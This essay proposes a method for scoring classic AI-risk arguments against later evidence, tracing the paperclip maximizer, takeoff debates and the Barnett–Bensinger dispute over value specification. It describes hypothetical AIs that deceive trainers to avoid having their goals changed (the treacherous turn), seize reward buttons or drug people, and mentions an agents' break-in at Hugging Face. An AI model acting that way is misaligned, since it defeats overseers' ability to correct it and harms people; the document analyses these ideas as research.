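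*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) illustrates the opposite danger. Jenner and Treutlein replied that existing work had already dealt with the gaps Grace found, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them. Grace had defined superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Jenner and Treutlein argued instead that people will keep building more capable systems until some of them could disempower humanity. They also counted a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever happens inside it. This may well be a better argument, but the repairs date from 2022 and cannot show what anyone meant in 2008. A gap in Grace's version also cannot show that Bostrom's version had the same gap.

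Reconstructions of the theory can differ widely. Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a philosophy paper, discusses an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions goal-directedness, so a discovery that language models lack stable goals would only be a reason to doubt the second premise, whereas it would contradict Grace's first claim outright. The paper also allows a few thousand years for the disaster, so nothing that has happened since 2008 could count as a failed prediction.

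AI Impacts had moved from one basic case to ten arguments by 2024. One is that AI might help a group of people impose a future that everybody else would hate, which requires no misaligned AI. Another is that AI will intensify competition that harms every competitor. The only person listed as having discussed the competition argument favourably is Robin Hanson, who spent much of 2008 arguing against Yudkowsky. If "the theory" means any argument that AI is an existential risk, then one of its best-known critics also counts as a contributor to it.

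A reconstruction works well as a checklist of premises for a scorer to look for in the older texts. Anything the scorer then attributes to an author should come from that author's own writing.

### A literature divided over takeoff

The speed of takeoff is the clearest case where the classic writers made different predictions. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that one AI project might improve itself so fast that it pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many small improvements spread across many firms, so no project would gain such a lead. In 2021 Yudkowsky had a related argument with Christiano, who shared his worry about misaligned AI but expected capability to rise fairly continuously, with slightly weaker systems arriving before each stronger one. The AI Impacts bibliography includes both debates.

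According to Adamczewski, the answer mattered because the assumption of a sudden jump supports three further claims in *Superintelligence*: that one AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and that there is likely to be a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

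Christiano and Grace dropped the sudden jump but still thought misalignment dangerous. On their account, badly aligned systems spread through the economy and human values slowly lose their influence. One reader of Adamczewski's piece pointed out that a single AI has to be far ahead of the next-best AI to seize a decisive advantage, while AI systems in general only have to be far ahead of people for people to lose control gradually. Adamczewski adds that most of the newer arguments had been made in less detail than the old ones, which makes them harder to score.

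Suppose AI systems pass from human level to far beyond it over ten years, with no sudden jump. The theory's prediction would have failed if the canon is *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, but succeeded if the canon is Christiano's posts. The AI Impacts list contains both, so it yields no prediction that those ten years could confirm or refute. The sensible course is to score the authors separately. When an author's predicted jump doesn't happen, the scorer should also re-examine any claims that author based on it, such as the claim about trial and error.

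The spread of opinion is also not a retreat under Shackel's rule about declared adherents, because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed publicly on this point. The charge would be stronger against someone who had argued for a sudden jump and later said the theory never needed it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* comes close to the second kind of statement, although it gives a commentator's view and not Yudkowsky's. It argues that people were right to lose confidence in a sudden takeoff, but that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments were sound and can also support progress that is fast without being sudden. That may be true of the arguments, but it does not change what Yudkowsky concluded from them in 2008.

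People also use "slow" for very different lengths of time. One commenter on Adamczewski's piece was confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough to be safe, while the Goodreads reviewer thought a slow one might take a year. Another commenter suspected that many people moved by the sudden-jump argument thought the jump less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. So a scorer should record the length of time an author had in mind, and not assume that everyone who wrote about a scenario was forecasting it.

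In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel says he no longer finds the central argument in *Superintelligence*, "and in related writing", very compelling. Readers can check the book but have to guess which related writing he means, so the theory he criticizes is in effect that one book. It would be unfair to count his criticism against Christiano's work, or to use Christiano's work to defend the book. Garfinkel still regards AI safety as a high priority.

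### Texts that change after publication

Much of the classic writing is on web pages, which, unlike printed books, can be edited after publication. A scorer therefore needs to know what text a page contained on the date that matters.

Arbital is the hardest case. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes a plan to redirect arbital.com links to the new pages once Yudkowsky approves, so a link in a 2016 essay may lead to a page with a 2025 layout and perhaps newer text. Anyone with an account can propose edits, although the LessWrong team applies a stricter standard to the better pages, particularly those in a single author's voice. The site also has "lenses", alternative versions of a page that appear as tabs sorted by how many people like them, so the version readers see first could change even if nobody edits the text.

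The import preserved a good deal. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016), by alexei and Eric B, still carries its editors' names and the date of its last update, 20 December 2016. LessWrong's edit-history page now records changes to lenses and summaries as well as to the main text. An older, independent mirror of Arbital lacks many of the site's features but is very useful for checking. A copy of Arbital's page about its planned discussion platform, saved from the mirror in April 2024, opens with the same sentences as the page on LessWrong. The visible differences are in layout, such as an inline note that has become a footnote. The match is reassuring for that page, but a scorer would have to repeat the comparison for each page that matters.

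LessWrong's own wiki has moved too. Its contents came from an earlier wiki on the hosting service Wikia, according to the launch announcement, *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*. LessWrong later moved those pages into its current system. The record of earlier wording could have been lost in either move, so the oldest version in a page's history may not be the first one written.

To avoid most problems with pages that change, the scorer should cite a dated version, using the edit history or a copy in a public web archive, and should date a sentence by the earliest version that contains it. A note that an author adds later counts as a new text with its own date. AI Impacts handles this well for its own wiki. It published *Ten arguments* as a snapshot, which critics can quote without worrying that it will change, and directed readers to the live page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an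 existential risk*, for the current text.

Interviews need care for other reasons. Garfinkel recorded his 158-minute podcast interview about a year before it came out, so he held those views earlier than the publication date suggests. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* also notes that interviews are less suited to close textual criticism than articles or forum posts. People speak loosely in a long interview, and few would want a critic to weigh every clause. When a speaker has published the same point in writing, the scorer should prefer the written version.

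### Fixing the rule first

A scorer could try all seven rules and publish only the most flattering verdict. If each rule had a 20% chance of producing a flattering verdict by luck, and the rules were independent, at least one would do so 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%, of the time. The rules overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the scorer would still be tempted to pick the best result. A scorer can prevent this by choosing the canon and publishing it, with reasons, before scoring anything.

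Researchers in other fields call this preregistration, and it is now used in the study of AI alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) registered a plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, to measure how often alignment papers show certain weaknesses. In its pilot, none of the coded papers had independent verification, as it had predicted. It also reported that alignment papers do consistently well at stating their own limitations.

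Preregistration gives weaker protection in a dispute about famous essays, because anyone likely to score them already knows the best quotations. Someone who has read the 2023 argument over GPT-4 cannot choose a canon without knowing how the choice will affect the result. A list that somebody else made before the outcome avoids this problem. The AI Impacts bibliography appeared on 6 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT, so nobody can have designed it to make the theory look good or bad in light of language models. It has serious gaps, and a scorer would have to add the older essays that the dispute is about. The scorer should mark these additions so that readers can see whether they change the result.

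Which texts count should also depend on the charge. If the charge is that Yudkowsky retreated, the list should contain everything he signed before the contrary evidence appeared, including the parts that help him. If the charge is that the public was misled, it should contain what the public read and heard. If the charge is that "the theory" failed, the list should cover several authors and keep each author's predictions separate.

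A scorer should use at least two sets of texts with different biases, such as the 2022 bibliography with its marked additions and a set of popular texts by the classic authors. If a claim gets the same score under both, the choice of texts probably did not determine the score. If the scores differ, the scorer should publish both and name the texts responsible, because a claim found only in the popular texts raises a different suspicion from one found throughout the literature.

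## Recording what a text claims and scoring it

Two people can agree on which texts count and still disagree about what a sentence in them claims. For example, one may read "could" as a polite "will", while the other reads it as "could in principle". A scorer can catch many of these disagreements early by writing down what each passage claims before checking whether the claim came true.

### The recording form

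| Entry | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Exact words | The full sentence, with enough of the text around it to make sense of any "this" or "if" |
| Date and version | The earliest dated version that contains those words |
| Kind of system | Any AI, a highly capable AI, or only a superintelligence |
| Strength | Possible, likely or near certain, or the author's own number |
| Conditions | What has to be true first, such as the AI having a single fixed goal |
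| Audience | Specialists, forum regulars or the general public |
| Kind of text | Argument, parable or toy problem |

The kind of system a claim is about often affects its score. If an author writes that a superintelligence would resist being switched off, a chatbot that doesn't resist does not count as a failed prediction. If the author never specified a system, the scorer should write "unclear" rather than take an answer from a different essay.

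The strength of a claim determines what evidence can support or refute it. A single example confirms a claim that something is possible, and almost nothing can refute such a claim. To check a claim that something is likely, the scorer needs to count how often it happened across a number of cases. One clear counterexample seriously weakens a claim that something is nearly certain.

The scorer should record the moral that the author draws from a parable, because the events in it are not predictions. For a toy problem, which is a deliberately simplified case such as an agent moving around a small grid, the scorer should record what the author says about how the result carries over to real systems. If the author says nothing about that, there is nothing to score.

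Next, the scorer writes two versions of the claim side by side: the boldest reading that a fair critic could defend, and the most cautious one that a fair defender could. Each should be a sentence that somebody could check. The scorer also notes which of the two the exact words support, because a critic's bold reading may be one that the author never asserted. Each reading then gets its own score:

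- hit, if the conditions hold and the claim turned out true;
- miss, if the conditions hold and it turned out false;
- not yet tested, if the conditions do not hold yet, or if the evidence would look the same either way.

Each passage gets two scores, one for the bold reading and one for the cautious reading, so that the scorer doesn't first have to decide which one the author meant, which is usually the point in dispute. If the bold reading turns out wrong and the cautious one right, a charge of retreat is worth investigating, but the critic still has to pass the five-part test.

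### The paperclip maximizer's two histories

The best-known example in the literature is an AI that turns the world into paperclips. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky helped write, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it values the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. This definition describes how the agent behaves but not how it came to be built, which people explain in two different ways.

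In the instruction version, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it makes them without limit. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. A review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab blames the disaster on a factory manager who failed to hire a philosopher to think through the goal he was programming in.

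In the training version, the developers try to teach the AI something useful, but training leaves it with a different goal that is worthless to people. The best way to satisfy that goal might happen to be making a vast number of molecules shaped roughly like paperclips, even though nobody asked for paperclips.

Researchers call the two failures outer and inner misalignment. *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, illustrates them with John, who makes requests of Mary. Outer misalignment occurs when John fails to ask for what he meant, and inner misalignment occurs when he asks correctly but Mary secretly doesn't care, so she makes mountains of paperclips when he wants a holiday in Bali. The post treats inner misalignment as much the harder problem because better wording cannot solve it.

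Many people trace the instruction version to Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is what the form looks like for that paper:

| Entry | Bostrom's 2003 paper |
| --- | --- |
| Exact words | "a superintelligence whose top goal is the manufacturing of paperclips" |
| Date and version | 2003; the copy on Bostrom's website is slightly revised |
| Kind of system | Only a superintelligence |
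| Strength | Possible: "seems perfectly possible" and "could result" |
| Conditions | Well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" |
| Audience | Readers of an academic volume on decision-making |
| Kind of text | Argument with an imagined example, in what Bostrom calls a "cartoonish sketch" of some ideas |

Bostrom blames the paperclip AI on an unspecified design mistake. The programmers might have worded an objective badly or installed a different goal from the one they intended. Nobody in the paper tells the AI to make paperclips, and Bostrom does not mention training. People cite the paper for the instruction version, but it fits neither story neatly, and a scorer working from memory would probably miss this.

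Bostrom later moved closer to the instruction version. In an interview, he described people designing an AI to run a paperclip factory, though he called this a cartoon example that stood in for a wider class of failures. He still presented such an AI as a possibility when he spoke to a public audience in Santa Fe. According to the NZ Herald, he said that "you could have" a superintelligence with this one goal, and that a bubble of paperclips would then spread through the universe.

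His book also changed one of the conditions. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, explains why Bostrom thought the instruction version could not be repaired by asking for ten paperclips and no more. An agent that only wants ten paperclips to exist can never be certain that it has made ten. If it is 99.9% sure, it will still prefer to use a planet's worth of resources on checking until it is 99.99% sure. The argument therefore does not need an unlimited goal, but it does need an agent that puts no value on anything else, including the resources used for checking, and a scorer should record this requirement.

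### What Yudkowsky intended, and when he said so

Yudkowsky also used the example in March 2003, when he wrote to the Extropians mailing list about hostile AIs with nothing but computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because of our moral make-up.

Yudkowsky (2004) gives more detail in a message to the SL4 mailing list. Keith Henson had suggested that an AI might think about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers because they work better, and then reconsider whether to fasten papers together at all. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He wrote that readers who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course".

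Neither message explains how the AI got its goal. The remark about building one suggests at most that a builder chose the goal, and it may only be a joke.

Yudkowsky later set out the training version in detail. In a passage that other LessWrong users have quoted, he imagines a company training an AI to do something like obey orders safely. Its staff patch one piece of bad behaviour after another until the system seems to "get it". In fact, it has become good enough at modelling people to predict what they reward and what they don't want to hear. Its final goal grows out of something like a reward counter on a computer chip. He calls the paperclip-factory story a distortion of the original example. The passage mentions TensorFlow, machine-learning software that Google released in 2015, so he cannot have written it before that year.

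In October 2022 he complained on Twitter about people who thought the example was about an AI carrying out a foolish order. This was about a month before ChatGPT appeared, so he was not reacting to its success. But it was also 19 years after the first message, and one LessWrong reader wondered why he had left a popular misreading uncorrected for so long.

The record therefore shows that Yudkowsky held the training version before ChatGPT existed. We can't tell from these two messages whether he already had it in mind in 2003.

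The wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum has renamed its paperclip maximizer entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to a historical note in the entry, many people took the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, but Yudkowsky "has since stated" that he originally meant an inner failure.

The words "has since stated" were a correction. The Alignment Forum's edit history shows that an earlier version of the note stated as fact, without attributing it to anyone, that the inner failure was the originally intended lesson. The page also credited the example first to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Three people who cited the wiki at different times could therefore give three different origins and each report the page accurately.

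Even after the renaming, the page is not fully consistent. It still includes Bostrom's phrase about turning the earth and then parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", which hardly describes molecular squiggles, so each sentence needs to be dated separately.

In the page's comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, some readers objected to the change. One argues that squiggle maximization is "a different idea" even if the two ideas share an origin. Another defends the instruction version as a good story for newcomers and says they have seen no argument that squiggles are more likely than anything else. Both comments are reasons to record the two versions separately, whichever came first.

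In the comments on a July 2024 post, somebody asked Yudkowsky how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to care mainly about small molecular squiggles. He answered "maybe 1:3 against", or one in four, but said he had never considered the question before and might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Taken as odds, two orders of magnitude stretch from 1:300 to 100:3, or from about 0.3% to about 97%, so a scorer should not record his answer as "likely". He also said that nothing else in his argument depends on the squiggles being small. He said it depends on the AI's goals having no value even to somebody with very broad sympathies.

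### Scoring the versions

| Version | Bold reading | Cautious reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's 2003 paper | Well-meaning programmers will probably give a superintelligence a worthless goal: *not yet tested, and not asserted in the paper* | A design mistake could give it one: *not yet tested* |
| Instruction version | A capable AI cannot tell what people mean by a simple instruction: *miss* | An AI can pursue a stated objective in ways nobody wanted: *hit* |
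| Training version | Training will probably leave a superintelligence with a goal of no value to people: *not yet tested* | Training could leave it with such a goal: *not yet tested* |

Nobody has built a paperclip maximizer, but that does not count as a failed prediction for any version. The wiki's editors say that paperclips made a good example partly because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer.

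Language models are evidence mainly about the instruction version. If a user asks one for help with making more paperclips, it will respond as though the user runs a business and doesn't want the planet destroyed. Barnett collected this sort of evidence about GPT-4, and it is enough to score the bold reading as a miss, if that reading covers AI in general. The miss does not automatically count against everyone who told the story. Arun, for example, never says that his AI misunderstands anybody, so it may know exactly what people want and make paperclips anyway.

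The cautious reading of the instruction version is easy to score as a hit, because one real case is enough. The program that circled for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners is one such case, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a much more serious one. Models that understand instructions in conversation can evidently still do harmful things when they act on their own. But a hit on a claim this weak is weak evidence that its author was a good forecaster, because many people who had never heard of the theory would have predicted the same.

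The training version is harder to test. Language models fit part of it, since their developers shape them by training and do not write their goals in by hand. But Yudkowsky argues that the AI behaves well once it can predict what its trainers want to see, so he would expect good behaviour whether or not its underlying goal is worthless. A polite chatbot is therefore no evidence against this version, and a rude one is not much evidence for it, because the claim is about what a superintelligence would ultimately want.

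### Checking what a group believed

Many disputed claims are about other people's beliefs. In one LessWrong thread, somebody complained that a paperclip maximizer would have to be intelligent enough to defeat humans and stupid enough to misread their goals. Another user replied that "essentially nobody believes" that an existentially dangerous AI would fail to understand human values. The user added that people had settled the matter more than a decade earlier, in the period of the genie essays, and that it now came up only when newcomers imagined that LessWrong's users believed this.

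The reply is a factual claim about a group, so the form works on it too. The kind of system is an AI capable of threatening humanity's existence. The same user allows that a weaker AI might well fail to understand what people value, so an old prediction that household robots would misunderstand their owners would not count against the reply. The strength is near certain, although "essentially" allows a few exceptions. The group and the period are vague, so the scorer has to specify them before looking for evidence.

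This matters especially because of the remark about newcomers. If people count as newcomers just because they believed in an AI that misunderstands, no evidence could contradict the reply. A scorer might define the group as everyone who had posted at least ten comments on the site before a given date, whatever those comments said.

Prominent texts support the reply fairly well. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. He plainly expected it to be able to do this, but he still thought the choice of its top goal was of the utmost importance, because the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it from achieving that goal. Yudkowsky similarly told Henson in 2004 that an AI which knew what paperclips were for would not care.

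But those are the leading authors, and "essentially nobody" includes their readers too. Comments are the best evidence of what readers thought, because they are numerous and dated, and most were not meant as official statements. In an older LessWrong thread about a genie that cures cancer by killing everyone, one person wrote that they would be amazed if the first AI "actually understands us", and expected something utterly alien. Another pointed to translation software that makes absurd mistakes because it knows so little about the world. That person thought the necessary knowledge could in principle be written in by hand, but that in practice there was too much of it.

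Neither comment refutes the reply outright. The first does not specify how powerful the AI would be, and the second is about ordinary software. But the first comes close, and it turned up in a single short thread, so the true answer may be "few people" rather than "essentially nobody". A scorer would need to read many more threads, and should choose them in advance by date and topic to avoid stopping at one memorable comment.

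If "essentially nobody" means fewer than 5% of the group, finding no believers in a random sample of 60 members would be reasonable support for the reply. If 5% did hold the belief, a sample of that size would contain none of them with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Finding none among ten members would be very weak support, since that would happen about 60% of the time even if 5% held the belief. The scorer should count people rather than comments, because one user can write thirty comments. Even then the sample is not random, because people who disagree with a post are probably more likely to comment on it.

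How others responded to a text is also evidence. If someone wrote that a superintelligence would misread its orders and five regulars corrected them within a day, the thread supports the reply. If the comment got many approving votes and no correction, it is evidence against the reply. The 2013 post that the reply cites is evidence in both directions. It shows that the correction was available by then, but its author presumably wrote it because somebody was making the mistake, or because critics were accusing people of it.

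### When two coders disagree

The form still leaves room for judgement, so at least two people should fill it in separately. If possible, they should work from passages without the authors' names. They can then measure how often they agree.

In an invented example, two coders sort 40 passages by whether the exact words support the bold reading or the cautious one. Both call the same 14 passages bold and the same 16 cautious. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder calling five of them bold. They therefore agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%.

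That sounds respectable, but two people would often agree by luck. Each coder called 19 passages bold and 21 cautious. If they had scattered those labels at random, the share on which they would be expected to agree is

(19/40)² + (21/40)² ≈ 0.50.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

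κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.50.

So the coders' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers usually call this moderate, and it is too low for a confident verdict that depends on a few passages. The number of bold passages could be as low as 14 of 40 (35%), if every disputed passage is really cautious, or as high as 24 of 40 (60%), if every one is bold, so these coders cannot say whether most of the passages are bold.

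The percentage alone can also mislead. Suppose both readers had called the same two passages bold and the same 28 cautious, and had disagreed on the other ten, with each reader calling five of them bold. They would still agree on 75% of the passages, but kappa would fall to about 0.13, because two people who call nearly everything cautious will agree most of the time even if they don't read carefully. A report should therefore include the four counts as well as kappa.

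Once they have measured their agreement, the coders should go through the ten disputed passages together and find out why they disagreed. One may have taken "AI" to mean superintelligence while the other took it to mean any AI. If so, they should sharpen the definition and test it on new passages, since agreement on the old ones might only show that they remember the discussion. If they still cannot agree on a passage, they should publish it as ambiguous rather than settle it with a coin toss, which would hide the disagreement.

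### When the scores diverge

In a second invented example, a scorer finds 10 tested claims in technical texts, of which 7 are hits, and 30 in popular texts, of which 12 are hits. The theory's hit rate is 70% in the technical texts and 40% in the popular ones. Pooling the two gives 19 hits out of 40, or 47.5%.

A defender will quote the 70% for technical claims and a critic the 40% for popular ones. The pooled figure depends on how many claims of each kind the scorer happened to collect, so it isn't a fair compromise between the two. With 30 technical claims and ten popular ones, at the same rates of success, the pooled figure would have been 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The theory's score would have risen from a little below half to clearly above it, although neither set of texts had become more accurate.

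The scorer should report 7 of 10 and 12 of 30 separately, and combine them only with a stated reason for the weights. Popular texts could reasonably get most of the weight if the reader wants to know how the public was likely to be misled, but little if the reader is deciding whether to fund technical research.

The gap between the technical and popular texts is uncertain. If the claims were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 40% to 89% for the technical texts and about 25% to 58% for the popular ones. These ranges overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because claims in this literature often depend on one another.

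If the gap remains, the scorer should find the claims responsible for it. Perhaps the popular texts dropped a condition that the technical ones included. If the same author wrote both, the scorer should check whether that author supplied the condition when challenged, which would make the omission a simplification. If different authors wrote them, the gap may only show that they disagreed. The scorer should publish the bold and cautious scores separately for each set, because an author can reach 70% by making either careful claims or easy ones, and the bold readings help to show which.

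All these percentages have to leave out the untested claims, because counting them as hits or misses would change the scores without any evidence. Suppose the technical texts also contained 15 claims about superintelligence that nobody can check yet. Counting those as misses would lower the technical score from 70% to 7 of 25, or 28%, while counting them as hits would raise it to 22 of 25, or 88%.

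The scorer should report how many claims are untested. A theory with seven hits out of ten tested claims, and 15 more untested, has much weaker support than "seven out of ten" suggests, particularly if the untested claims are the ones that make the theory alarming. For example, a good record on how boat-racing programs behave would be only weak evidence about superintelligence.

An author also should not be able to use "not yet tested" as a defense forever. Next to each untested claim, the scorer should write what would make it testable and what result would then count as a miss. For the claim that a superintelligence would seek resources whatever its goal, one possible entry is a system that clearly outperforms people at nearly everything, has a chance to gain resources that would serve its goal, and does not take it. If neither the author nor the scorer can describe such a result, the scorer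 should record that, because a claim that no result could contradict will never become testable.

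## First case: did the theory say AI would take instructions literally?

The best-documented dispute over what the classic writers claimed began in October 2023, when Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Critics had been saying that GPT-4 behaves nothing like the literal-minded genies in Yudkowsky's stories, and the MIRI side had answered that the hard part was always making an AI care. Barnett thought this exchange overlooked a claim that MIRI had actually made.

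### Understanding, specifying and caring

The dispute is hard to follow because it involves three claims that sound alike:

- the understanding claim, that an advanced AI will not understand what people value;
- the specification claim, that it is hard to produce an explicit function or procedure that ranks outcomes about as people would;
- the caring claim, that it is hard to make an AI pursue what people value, however well it understands them.

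Suppose a restaurant owner goes abroad for a year and leaves a manager in charge. The manager may know exactly how the owner likes things done without the owner having a written guide that settles every question. Even a manager who has both may prefer to steal from the restaurant.

Barnett grants that MIRI's writers never made the understanding claim, and he warns readers of this at the top of his post. He says they made both the specification claim and the caring claim, and now talk as if they had made only the caring claim. On his account, an AI that merely understands human values may lie about them or say nothing, so its developers cannot rely on what it knows. But developers who have solved value specification have a function they can consult and could, in principle, connect to a system that maximizes whatever function it is given.

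He thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor how good or bad an outcome was and use its answers as an "adequate" measure of human values, meaning about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He adds that this would not make any AI care about the answers. He concludes that MIRI's writers should move some way towards thinking alignment is easier than they used to believe.

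### The texts Barnett cited

The oldest text in the dispute is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man uses a device called the Outcome Pump to try to get his mother out of a burning building. Yudkowsky specifies that the device takes no English input. Its owner holds up a photograph so that the scanners can pick out his mother, then sets a "future function" that favours outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. He also shouts his request, but only for luck. The device cannot misread a verbal instruction because it never receives one. The fault is in the function he wrote, which leaves out nearly everything he wanted.

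Barnett reads the essay as about getting all of a person's judgements into a wish. The wording supports this reading, since Yudkowsky refers to the message length needed to describe "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like an ordinary person's judgements rather than an ideal moralist's. But Yudkowsky's remedy is a genie that shares all its owner's criteria, so the owner would not need to wish at all. A reader can fairly take the essay as support for the specification claim or the caring claim, but it is poor support for the understanding claim.

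Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) gave defenders their slogan. In the essay, programmers give a young AI a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome, when nobody fully understands human values. The AI later becomes clever enough to understand what they meant, but it keeps maximizing what they wrote. Barnett points out that this AI is not ignoring a good instruction. On this reading, the slogan relies on the specification claim, because the trouble starts with a badly written function.

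Bensinger accepts that reading of his essay. He says he wrote it soon after learning about the subject and before he worked at MIRI, and that parts of it now seem false or confusing. In particular, it seems to assume that programmers could give an AI a utility function at all, which he doubts.

In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky uses a fable to explain why people should expect alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy. When it gets smarter, it offers to inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then realizes that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it also knows that the programmers would change its goal if they saw its plan, so it behaves reassuringly and they think their work is going well.

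Barnett takes the fable as evidence that Yudkowsky saw a badly chosen objective as a main reason alignment is hard. Bensinger replies that the AI in the fable speaks good English and works out what its programmers don't want, so it does understand them. Both are right, but Bensinger's point counts against a claim Barnett had already given up, that Yudkowsky expected AI to misunderstand its programmers.

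Barnett quotes a remark from Soares's 2016 paper on value learning that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger supplies the rest of the paragraph and takes Soares to mean something like surgery on an AI's mind. A programmer would look inside the AI for its model of a person, find the part that represents the person's preferences, and connect that part to the AI's own goals. Without the rest of the paragraph, the remark looks like a plain statement of the specification claim.

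The connection could break as the AI learned more. In Soares's example, programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world. The AI then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model no longer contains basic carbon atoms for the tool to count. The AI becomes indifferent between almost all the outcomes it thinks possible, and acts on the tiny remaining chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere. A chatbot's sensible answers about right and wrong are not much evidence about this problem, so the paper supports Barnett less than his quotation suggests.

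He has better evidence in Soares's 2017 talk, which discusses the story in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares calls this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and says the first difficulty is that Mickey's objective left out other things he cares about. Later he says the critical work is mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in ensuring that the part of the system that chooses actions is properly connected to the result of that process. Soares lists the learning process first, which counts against the claim that MIRI only ever worried about the connection.

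Barnett and Bensinger quote the same passage from MIRI's technical agenda, each to support his own side. It begins with the caring claim: people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway, so an AI that works out what its makers intended might be equally unmoved. It then says that writing out the operators' full intentions in a form a machine can read is "implausible if not impossible", and recommends that the machine learn values from training data, as programs learn to recognize cats. Language models came to understand human values in roughly this way, so at least one MIRI text pointed to a possible source of an answer to part of the specification problem.

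The evidence from Arbital is mixed. Barnett took his definition of value identification from a page that describes it as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent. Bensinger objects that the page is a three-sentence stub that doesn't specify whether the pinpointing happens in the agent's beliefs or its goals. Another Arbital page discusses a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and reports that by 2017 every formal proposal for learning such a function had quickly failed.

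Barnett's strongest evidence is a sentence from Arbital's page on the complexity of value, which he quoted in a later exchange with Yudkowsky. According to the page, making a nice AI might be easy if niceness were simple to encode, even though paperclip maximizers are possible, but it is foreseeably quite hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This is very close to the specification claim, and the page gives it as a reason why alignment is hard.

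### How the MIRI authors answered

In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky says that critics have missed the difference between what a system believes and what it prefers. He compares this with the philosopher David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He says the essay is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before it would be safe to give it enormous power. He guesses a few tens of thousands of bits and uses 13,333 as an example, but says any number between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem.

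Even at the bottom of that range, a goal picked at random would almost certainly be wrong. The chance of getting 100 yes-or-no choices right by coin toss is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. One LessWrong commenter objected that if a random goal is almost certain to be wrong even when the right one is simple, the complexity of human values adds little to the theory's argument. On this view, the real difficulty is that nobody knows how to steer an AI toward the right goal.

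Yudkowsky also says he made no claim in the essay about how hard it is to put the information in. The essay is consistent with people doing it by typing in 13,333 answers. He adds that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the burning building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

Someone who appears to be Barnett replied that this still misses the point, because language models not only understand instructions but also carry them out as intended. Barnett developed the argument in a later exchange, arguing that if a program already exists that rates outcomes well, an AI does not need all of human values in its goals. It only needs the goal "maximize this program's output", which is a very short instruction.

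Yudkowsky answered that any function plugged into an AI has to exist as something physical. If the function is a person pressing a button, an AI that wants button presses may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expected supervisors to keep control in practice, partly because checking work tends to be easier than producing it. By this point they were disagreeing about what will work, which they couldn't settle by quoting old essays.

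Bensinger makes the same objection by analogy. "Dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short instruction, he says, and nobody thinks that it solves alignment. He asks what a model's moral judgement adds if it is only as good as a person's, since developers could already ask a person. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a short pointer is enough to make an AI care, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore GPT-4, because a developer can consult a model millions of times while training another system, and nobody could make that many telephone calls. Bensinger himself asks whether the benefit Barnett has in mind is getting huge numbers of new moral judgements without hiring thousands of people.

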